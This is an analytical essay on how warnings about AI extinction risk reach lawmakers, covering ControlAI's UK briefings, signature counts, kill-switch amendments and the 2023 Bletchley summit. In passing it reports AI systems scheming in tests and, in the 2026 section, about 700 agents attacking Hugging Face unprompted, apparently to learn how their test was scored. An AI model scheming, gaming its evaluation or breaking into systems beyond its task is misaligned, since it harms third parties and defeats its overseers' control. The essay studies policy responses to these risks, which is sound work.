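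Fortune attributes the difference to timing. When Hinton resigned in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old, most people were astonished by it, and data centres were not yet a political issue. His warning had to succeed on its own merits, whereas Coxon's arrived during a backlash. This is plausible, but Fortune is comparing a handful of cases that differ in almost every respect, including the wording of the warnings. Views also measure only reach, and nobody knows how many of Coxon's 142 million views changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

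**Signatories.** If witnesses are independent, a listener can multiply their ratios. Twenty people with a ratio of only 1.2 each give

1.2²⁰ ≈ 38

which would raise 5% to about 67%. But suppose all twenty believe in the danger because they read the same book, and none of them checked it. Once the listener has heard the first, the other nineteen add nothing, and the answer stays at about 6%. Between those two figures lies most of the disagreement about what open letters prove.

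Agreement among people who learned an argument from the same source can still be evidence for it. A thousand mathematicians may all have learned a proof from the same paper, and their agreement still counts for a great deal because any of them would have objected to a mistake. The weight of the signatories' agreement likewise depends on whether they would have rejected the argument if it were wrong. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's readers include people who have tried hard to refute them and others who joined a reading group and enjoyed the social side, and a list of names doesn't show which are which.

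*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of the leading AI companies, had 1,134 signatories in a copy of the list from 28 July 2026. Nearly half of them (533) worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed. OpenAI employed 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Employees run little risk by agreeing with their boss in public, and colleagues hear the same arguments. The signatures from rival companies are more useful evidence because those employees work under different managers and see different systems, although they still read much of the same research.

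Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous. Readers can't check their expertise, and they haven't risked their reputations. But people who hide their names presumably think that signing could harm them, and a signature is more informative when the signer takes a risk by giving it. The formula also requires the number of employees who saw the statement and chose not to sign, which the list doesn't include.

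The same reasoning applies to people who never claimed to be experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where creators of videos about romance novels, climate change and technology tips got advice on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. On the other side, WIRED (2026) reports that a group called Build American AI gave creators sample lines about China, one of which ended "I'm Team USA!!!", and that influencers often do not disclose who is paying them.

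A viewer who hears the extinction warning from five such creators may assume that each reached that conclusion independently. If they all learned it on the same afternoon in Berkeley, they are closer to one independent source than five. They may still be very persuasive, since complex contagion doesn't require independent contacts.

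## What lawmakers respond to

The experiments on arguments and messengers tested students, online panels and a few AI experts, but not legislators. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021 and recorded how the offices responded.

### Six emails to state legislators

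Each office received one of six emails at random, each combining one of three kinds of content with one of two frames. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. One frame was about economic and geopolitical competition, and the other about social and ethical effects. Schiff and Schiff later gave two examples of the stories, the growing rivalry between the US and China and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

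An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10% of control offices had hypothetically engaged, the rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. With roughly 2,400 offices in each group, a gap of 0.6 points could easily be chance, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. They had good reason to expect expert information to work better, because AI is technical and governments constantly ask for more expertise on it.

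The same organisation sent every email, so the experiment can't show whether a more famous or more trusted sender would have done better. Offices responded less to the control email, which was entirely about the sender, than to a story or a fact sheet about AI. An unknown group therefore probably gains little by using its first email to introduce itself. But the control email also had the dullest link, which may explain part of the difference.

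Legislators engaged equally with the two frames, whatever their party. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that, as a result, the legislatures most in need of information are often the hardest to reach. The emails were sent about a year before ChatGPT was released, and none was about extinction.

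A click is also a very small commitment, the lowest level on the scale from attention to enforcement, and a staff member may have clicked rather than the lawmaker.

### Whether the public leads Congress

Legislators also hear about AI from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets on AI from members of Congress. He asked whether the public's attention to AI predicted Congress's attention later. In simplified form, the model is

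*C*ₜ = *a* + *bC*ₜ₋₁ + *cP*ₜ₋₁ + error

where *C* is attention in Congress, *P* is attention among the public and *t* is the period. The term *bC*ₜ₋₁ allows for Congress simply continuing to talk about whatever it was talking about before. If *c* is still above zero, the public leads.

Schiff found that public discussion led discussion in Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on ethics, where many people say the public should have a special voice. One reason may be that members of Congress were already discussing ethics far more than the public was. The ethics frame appeared in 28% of tweets from Congress, compared with 5% of the public's.

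Schiff cautions that the method can only suggest causes. Lawmakers and the public could both be reacting to the same news story, with the public reacting faster. People who tweet about AI are also an unrepresentative sample of voters, and Schiff did not measure an extinction frame. He notes that a frame about AI safety became more popular only after his data end.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

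*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and asked 504 the same questions a year later.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
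| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose 18 points, far more than sampling error would produce, but the data can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of public warnings about AI. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, since it came out between the two survey waves and officials could try it for themselves. But the second wave also began in the month when Hinton left Google and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

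Of the officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. If Kumkale and colleagues are right that a speaker's credibility matters most to people without an opinion, officials like these should be unusually open to a trusted messenger. But the policies they supported were fairly conventional. 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, and 72% wanted regulation to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

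### A briefing in Westminster

ControlAI has taken the extinction warning directly to British legislators. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez has published two accounts of how she does it. In the first, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she writes that she began by looking for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. This was slow, so she started writing to others without an introduction and following up repeatedly. More of them agreed to meet than she expected. Between 80% and 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and their few staff had no time to study it.

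A typical briefing takes 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. García Martínez begins by handing over the 2023 statement. She explains who Hinton and his fellow AI researcher Yoshua Bengio are, then waits while the politician reads the list of signatories. Some remark that Bill Gates is on it. She relies on these names because if she said herself that AI could cause extinction, the politician would ask how, and she thinks a policy adviser lacks the authority to make that case alone.

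If the politician suspects company heads of exaggerating the risk to attract investors, the advocate points to the scientists, and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares in order to speak. She relies first on expertise and then, when someone questions the motive, on testimony from people who spoke against their own financial interest. This approach sounds sensible, but she has no meetings that began differently to compare it with.

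García Martínez then explains that engineers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, so even their makers understand them poorly. Companies are now building systems that act by themselves, and researchers have found that some scheme in tests. She argues that AI companies should have to show that their products are safe before people use them, as bridge builders and drug makers do. She keeps the explanation short because politicians who support the campaign will have to defend it in their own words. She also brings newspaper articles and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped run to show that voters care.

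She was unprepared for some answers. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Another interrupted to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions practical steps earlier. At the end she asks the politician to sign ControlAI's statement and to suggest colleagues who might be interested.

In the second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez also gives advice on seeming trustworthy. She thinks that in Parliament, where everybody is promoting something, confidence counts for little and admitting the limits of one's expertise helps more. She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to respond differently, but found that a background in computing, or a child who works in technology, mattered more than party.

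### The word "extinction"

By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement. Before fully launching the campaign, ControlAI had shown the statement to several staff members and MPs, who all advised, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them.

The advisers were plainly wrong about the word, but it is less clear that they were wrong about the idea. The statement's first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is true whatever a signatory thinks of the risk. In their own voice, signatories say only that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. A Labour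 MP could sign this to remind the government of its promise. So the statement's more than a hundred signatures don't show that a hundred politicians would themselves say that AI might kill everyone.

A milder statement might also have attracted twice as many names, or half as many. ControlAI offered everybody the same text, so nobody knows.

### Where the signatures came from

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI reported 125 signatories, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It had held more than 160 meetings. On the EA Forum, lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign and reported that 48.5% of politicians who had not supported it before a meeting signed afterwards. If that rate applied to all 160 meetings, they produced

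0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

signatures, which leaves 47 that came some other way. The real number of converts is probably lower, because some meetings were follow-ups or with staff only. By February, García Martínez had given 126 first briefings directly to parliamentarians. At 48.5%, those would account for 61 signatures and leave 64 unexplained, though later briefings would explain a few of them.

The post says that the signatories "came from" the meetings, but its conversion rate leaves out politicians who signed by email or before the meeting. The post estimates that constituents' emails account for only five to ten signatures. Many of the rest probably came through other politicians, since García Martínez describes supporters introducing colleagues and MPs finding it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. For perhaps a third to a half of the signatories, the effective messenger may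 therefore have been a fellow parliamentarian, a name on a list or an email, with the briefing playing little part.

A year earlier, García Martínez had reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met signed, which is about 23 of 70. If 78 of 160 had signed after a meeting by May 2026, the later 90 meetings produced about 55 signatures, a rate of 61%. The pitch may have improved, and AI was in the news more often. But some politicians briefed in spring 2025 may have taken months to decide, which would make the first rate too low and the later one too high. Both rates also leave out everyone who ignored the emails.

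García Martínez says growth became "non-linear" after 40 or 50 supporters, as complex contagion would predict. The published totals don't clearly show this. The campaign averaged just under eight signatories a month over its first sixteen months, and kept about the same pace as it went from slightly over 100 in February to 125 in early May. At the end of July, the journalist Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, still put the number at "more than 125". By then ControlAI was working on legislation, so it may have stopped seeking signatures. Meetings may have become easier to get even if signatures did not come faster.

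### Comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI's speed was "at or near the top" and that it had used fewer resources than any comparable campaign. The table shows ControlAI and four of the eight, with rates calculated from the post's figures.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Months | Per month | Parliamentary staff | Per staff-year |
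|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 36 | 1.4 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |

ControlAI compares well, but the claim about resources holds only if Zero Hour's volunteers are counted. If only paid parliamentary staff are counted, Zero Hour may have been just as efficient. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs, while ControlAI's total also includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two Houses, so it recruited about 46 MPs, or roughly three a month, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge.

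A good reply, made in the post, is that the other campaigns started with big advantages. The People's Pledge had a rich chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask had 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and those MPs signed an early day motion, a parliamentary device that commits them to very little. ControlAI started with no contacts and was warning about a danger that few voters had heard of. The other campaigns were also all fairly successful, so comparing ControlAI with them is a harder test than comparing it with a random sample.

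However, lgonza and the co-author chose the comparators and rated the difficulty of each request themselves. They rated ControlAI's request as "high" difficulty, although the group's statement attributes its most startling claim to other people. They also say ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of roughly 1,400. Including the devolved legislatures brings the total to well over 1,600 and the share to below 8%. They count time from December 2024, whereas García Martínez dates her first briefings to September.

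These are small errors and debatable choices, and most of them favour ControlAI. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The writers disclosed all of this and asked for criticism. Their finding that the campaign was unusually quick for an obscure cause looks sound. Their conclusion that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk needs much more evidence, because it depends on what the signatures lead to.

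According to the post, government records show that ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry had 8.7 meetings for every one that other groups had. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

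As the writers concede, this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to publish. The records also don't show that the companies argued against ControlAI. Many of the 530 meetings may have been about data centres or government contracts, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the statement on extinction. The count is most useful as a sign of access to ministers, who decide which bills the government supports and had hardly spoken to ControlAI.

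### From signatures to legislation

In December 2025, some MPs who had signed on to the campaign also used debates and articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence. The subject came up in two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one of which was about an international moratorium.

In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd (2025) told the Lords in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligent systems but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". Three weeks later, the AI minister, Narayan (2025), used the same sentence in an answer to an MP, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*. A standard reply like this shows that the department has noticed the question, but not necessarily that it has changed its policy.

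On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 other MPs from three parties backed it. In *Alex Sobel's amendment*, Sobel proposed letting the government give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. The government did not endorse the amendment.

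At most about a quarter of the roughly 46 MPs who signed ControlAI's statement also put their names to NC12. Adding a name to an amendment takes about as much effort as signing a statement, so this suggests that much of the support was shallow, unless ControlAI and Sobel didn't ask the other signatories.

The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that a clause requiring a strategy on foreign technology, which lacked the government's support, lost by 77 votes to 255. NC12 apparently did not make it into the bill either, since Sobel then used PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* to urge the Lords to take his kill switch forward in the autumn. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed a similar amendment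 in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. In the US, an AI Kill Switch Act was also at an early stage.

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict the steps leading to it and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Offenders could face prison or large fines.

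Sobel's bill to ban superintelligent AI has very little chance of passing. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, on the day the bill was introduced, that the government would not support it because a ban was not the "right approach", but was exploring narrower measures on national security. MPs often use these bills for publicity, and Sobel had said beforehand that his might not bring about an international agreement but would make the government face the threat, which it may already have done to some extent.

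On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which was meant to help officials learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent a recurrence, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause from the same week that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A clause backed by ministers and their majority is far more likely to pass than anything ControlAI had drafted.

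By late October 2026, the campaign had led to many signatures, several debates, an amendment that the Commons had left out, and a bill without the government's support. The kill switch was not law, and the cyber bill was still going through Parliament.

ControlAI probably doesn't deserve much of the credit for the government's clause. OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face in July, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links that attack to amendments by another peer, Lord Tarassenko, to give the UK's AI Security Institute statutory powers. Britain also had a new prime minister, whose AI minister attends cabinet. Months of briefings may have helped politicians understand the hack when it came, but the government might well have reacted the same way without the campaign.

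### Blunt and moderate wording

People who want legislators to act on superintelligence disagree about how to describe it. Some would start with extinction and ask for a ban, while others would start with risks legislators already accept and ask for smaller measures.

García Martínez makes a good case for bluntness. A politician who has heard a softened version hasn't been persuaded of the actual problem, and may feel deceived on learning what the campaign really believes. Politicians from different parties talk to each other, so a campaign that changes its message for each audience soon loses their trust. Campaigns also tend to ask for laws that match the problem they describe, and a law about deepfakes won't stop anybody from building an uncontrollable machine. Early advice about what politicians will accept comes from only a handful of people. A campaign that drops its main message after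 five discouraging conversations never learns whether the sixth would have gone differently, or whether the first few signatures would have made the message acceptable to other politicians.

The case for moderate messages is also strong. Messages about extinction ranked last in Trippenbach and colleagues' comparison, and Roniger's readers found her fearful article less credible than the others. Busy legislators want something they can do this year, and safety tests or a duty to report incidents would help against loss of control even if legislators don't believe it is a real risk. In Engagious's focus groups, people supported such measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A demand for a worldwide ban gives a minister an easy reason to refuse, and the campaigner who makes it may lose the trust of the officials who draft narrower rules. Milder wording also avoids overstating how much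 experts agree.

A campaign can be blunt about the danger and modest in its demands, though the two sides often treat wording and demands as one choice. ControlAI's statement comes close to this combination, since it mentions extinction but asks only for regulation the government had already promised. The bill does nearly the opposite. It demands a complete ban, but the definition Pinsent Masons quotes is about serious damage to UK security. NC12 has similar wording, as ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence by its ability to compromise national security, escape oversight and upset international stability. The campaign relied more on the language of security as it came closer to legislation.

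Supporters of the same statement can also want quite different things. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognising superintelligence as a threat, with guardrails, and also investing seriously in British AI. People who want to stop the AI race and people who want Britain to have a stake in it can both sign a statement about national security.

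García Martínez is willing to compromise on policy. She tells campaigners to protect the essential parts of a proposal and not to let it fail over a minor detail. She disagrees with moderates about which parts are essential.

British ministers rejected a ban and then proposed inspections, which gives some support to the case for modest demands. Those who favour bluntness can reply that the call for a ban made inspections look reasonable. One year of evidence from one country cannot prove either view. It is even weaker evidence about wording, because no one approached similar politicians with a milder description of the same danger.

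ControlAI could test the wording with the emails it already sends. It could write to 1,400 members of the two Houses, mentioning extinction in the first line to a random half and national security to the rest. If about 10% normally agreed to a meeting, 700 emails of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference of four or five percentage points. Members talk to each other, so they would probably notice the two versions, which would make the result harder to interpret. Using two versions might also trouble a campaigner who tells others to keep their message the same for everyone, although ControlAI would believe both.

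## Case histories of warnings that reached governments

Famous people warned governments about superintelligence in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Officials acted after each warning, but it is hard to tell whether they acted because of it. For example, British ministers proposed inspecting AI companies after both a serious hack and more than a year of briefings by ControlAI.

### How one case can test a cause

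A historian can start by checking the dates, since a warning cannot cause a decision that officials had already made. But the fact that a warning came first proves little by itself.

Citations are better evidence, but ministers also quote eminent people to support plans they already had. Suppose ministers persuaded by a scientist quote that scientist 80% of the time, and ministers with other reasons do so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.60, or about 1.3, so a historian who was 30% confident that the scientist was responsible should become only 36% confident. A private memo, written before the decision, that gave the scientist's argument as the reason would be far more informative. If persuaded ministers left such memos 40% of the time and other ministers 5%, the ratio would be 8, and the historian's confidence would rise from 30% to 77%. Nobody seems to have published such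 a memo about superintelligence.

The hardest question is whether officials would have done the same thing without the warning. It helps to compare the case with others, such as one where officials ignored a warning from equally eminent people a few years earlier, or one where another country heard the same warning and acted differently. Sometimes officials turn out to have planned the action before the warning.

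Each case has four possible explanations, which make different predictions, though several can be true at once. If the messenger's standing matters most, officials should act when eminent people speak, even in quiet times. If a visible event matters most, the same warning should fail before the event and succeed after it. If industry interest matters most, governments should adopt measures that AI companies want or can easily live with. If public pressure matters most, governments should act after public attention rises and address whatever voters are upset about.

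### 2023: two letters, a resignation and a summit

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed it, but Yudkowsky did not. He wrote in *TIME* that the letter asked for too little. He argued that the most likely result of building superintelligence was the death of everyone on Earth, and that governments should halt large training runs indefinitely and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

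Both warnings came up in the White House press room on 30 March, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). A reporter said that a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted regulation and asked whether they would get it. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed many of their concerns and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The Blueprint was from October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The reporter then read out Yudkowsky's prediction, attributing it to an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and people laughed. Jean-Pierre laughed too, remarked on the reporter's delivery and repeated that there was a process.

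The exchange is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was the wrong messenger, because the reporter had set the question up as a joke, asking whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". The thousand signatories, who had far more standing, got a more respectful answer, but their warning led to no more policy than his did.

Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government published their joint account of the meeting as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Its list of risks, quoted in The National (2023), ran from disinformation and national security "to existential threats". The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction six days after the meeting, so it can't have introduced the subject to Downing Street. But all three executives signed the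 statement, so Sunak had already heard from three of its signatories in person. On 7 June his government announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

Sunak (2023) explained his reasons on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He quoted the statement in full and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", without naming any of them. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over loss of control and that some experts thought it would never happen. He was acting anyway because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks", which treated the companies' warnings as testimony against interest.

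The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had used the same statement in September. According to ANSA (2023), she credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. Both leaders relied on a list of signatories rather than any one famous person. A list is harder to dismiss as one person's eccentricity, and a politician who cites it doesn't have to defend Hinton's other views.

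Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models but declined "to rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. The summit took place at Bletchley Park in early November. According to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), 28 governments, including China's, signed a declaration acknowledging potentially catastrophic risk. Some British officials had hoped that other countries would back Britain's task force to test models from around the world before release, but the US commerce secretary used the summit to announce a separate American institute. A British minister had already suggested that the government's next legislative programme would contain no AI bill.

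Before the summit, *Taking control* (2023) set out what advocates would count as success. Voluntary measures that ignored extinction would be insufficient. At an adequate summit, governments would acknowledge that further development posed an extinction risk and agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI, with developers having to prove that very advanced systems were safe. At an excellent one, they would agree on concrete measures. Governments at Bletchley acknowledged the potential for catastrophe but did not agree to any limits, so the summit fell short of adequate. On the uptake ladder, Britain reached the second step, a public statement. The new institute had staff and money, but it could test only what companies chose to give it.

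### What explains Bletchley

ChatGPT's release is the most likely reason the British government began to take warnings about AI more seriously. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, says that its arrival "galvanis[ed]" concern that the government's light-touch approach was not enough. Hawking had warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race, when he was at least as famous as Hinton was in 2023. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the United Nations in 2019 that AI might mean "pink-eyed terminators", but policy didn't change. As late as July 2022, the government was telling regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than "hypothetical" ones.

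An event can prompt a government to act without determining which problem it addresses. After ChatGPT, Sunak could have held a summit about jobs or cheating in schools. The people who had warned about catastrophe for years offered him a different agenda and researchers to staff the new institute. Their standing probably influenced the summit's subject more than the decision to do something about AI.

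The idea of a summit predated the 2023 warnings. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the same Lords committee that called superintelligence a distraction from mundane risks also proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. Britain was looking for a role as a convenor after leaving the European Union, and might well have hosted an event even without Hinton or the letters.

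Industry interests could explain the result, since the companies were consulted early and accepted no binding duties. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes to Meredith Whittaker, an industry critic, the objection that some prominent signatories of the letters ran the companies and could have paused on their own. But British governments had preferred light regulation since at least 2017, so Sunak didn't need executives to persuade him not to legislate.

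The case for industry influence is stronger in the US Senate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that they offered senators a shared story about AI in which stricter approaches looked infeasible or even anti-American. Her study shows how the witnesses argued, but not whether senators would have acted differently if they had heard from trade unionists instead. The hearings produced no federal law on advanced AI. Some companies wanted that outcome, while others said they did not.

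Public pressure is the weakest explanation for what governments did in 2023. Few people searched for "AI regulation" that year, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite political research suggesting that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public ranks low. The Bletchley summit fits that pattern well. Polls did find public support for the warnings, although later writers sometimes misreport it. *Measuring the Machine* says 59% of Americans supported the "Pause letters", its name for both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, but the figure comes from a Rethink Priorities question about the extinction statement, which doesn't call for a pause.

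The same warnings had different results elsewhere. President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hinton said much the same thing to each government, so his standing can't explain why one set up an institute, the United States ordered companies to report, and the European Union carried on negotiating its law.

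### October 2025: famous names without a new event

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as they had the 2023 statement on extinction. So did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one.

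Few petitions have carried both Bannon's and Rice's signatures. If people trust speakers who share their outlook, almost any American could find a trusted name on the list. But most of these signatories added reach and likeability rather than expertise, and a senator could reasonably question the Duke of Sussex's knowledge of machine learning.

Lord Browne had a different kind of authority, as a former British defence secretary. As he retired from the House of Lords, the defence think tank RUSI published his *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, in which he wrote that superintelligence threatened humanity on a scale comparable to nuclear war. He recalled that physicists had worried the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and had gone ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. He argued that AI scientists are saying the opposite,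 because they see no technical way to control machines more intelligent than people. He named Hinton and Bengio and noted that company heads had also acknowledged the danger.

This is a good example of a warning passing from scientists to someone officials recognise as one of their own. His comparison makes AI scientists sound more united than surveys have found them to be. He asked Britain to prohibit superintelligence and then persuade other countries to do the same. He also noted that Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, still evaluates models only with companies' consent.

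The immediate policy response was slight. In March 2026, five months after the statement, the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the framework covered children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. None of these topics involves loss of control over AI, so the framework shows no sign that the statement's conservative signatories influenced Trump's staff.

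A bill eventually adopted the statement's main demand. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department had staff and safety rules in place. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to correct a fault. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

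The bill's timing weakens the case for crediting the statement. Sanders introduced it eleven months after the statement, but only about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Its terms also differ. AP describes Sanders's ban as permanent, while the statement would allow the prohibition to end. The bill also includes a pause on systems well short of superintelligence, which the statement did not. Both versions of the bill are in committee, which puts them on the third step of the ladder.

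The 2025 statement comes closest to testing whether the standing of signatories can change policy by itself. Famous people signed it, but no new event accompanied it and company leaders didn't sign. It led to press coverage and later speeches but did not change policy. However, its signatories asked for much more than those of the 2023 statement had, and a different president was in office, so this doesn't show that a milder statement from the same people would have failed too.

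### 2026: a hack, an appeal from the industry and an accord

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test was scored. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Officials who took loss of control seriously could now cite a named victim and figures from an investigation, whereas before they had to rely on arguments, laboratory tests or the word of an expert.

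The warnings that followed came largely from inside the industry. By late July more than a thousand employees of the leading companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Amodei also warned that month of automated systems seizing "the entire internet" within six to twelve months.

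Hinton briefed Congress, and Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Few messengers on any subject get such audiences. A briefing is on the first step of the ladder, however, because those who attend don't have to promise anything.

Congress was already considering AI legislation. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. On 15 September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed three proposals: Kennedy's kill switch, Sanders's ban and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None had a timetable for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote. A day later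 Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut".

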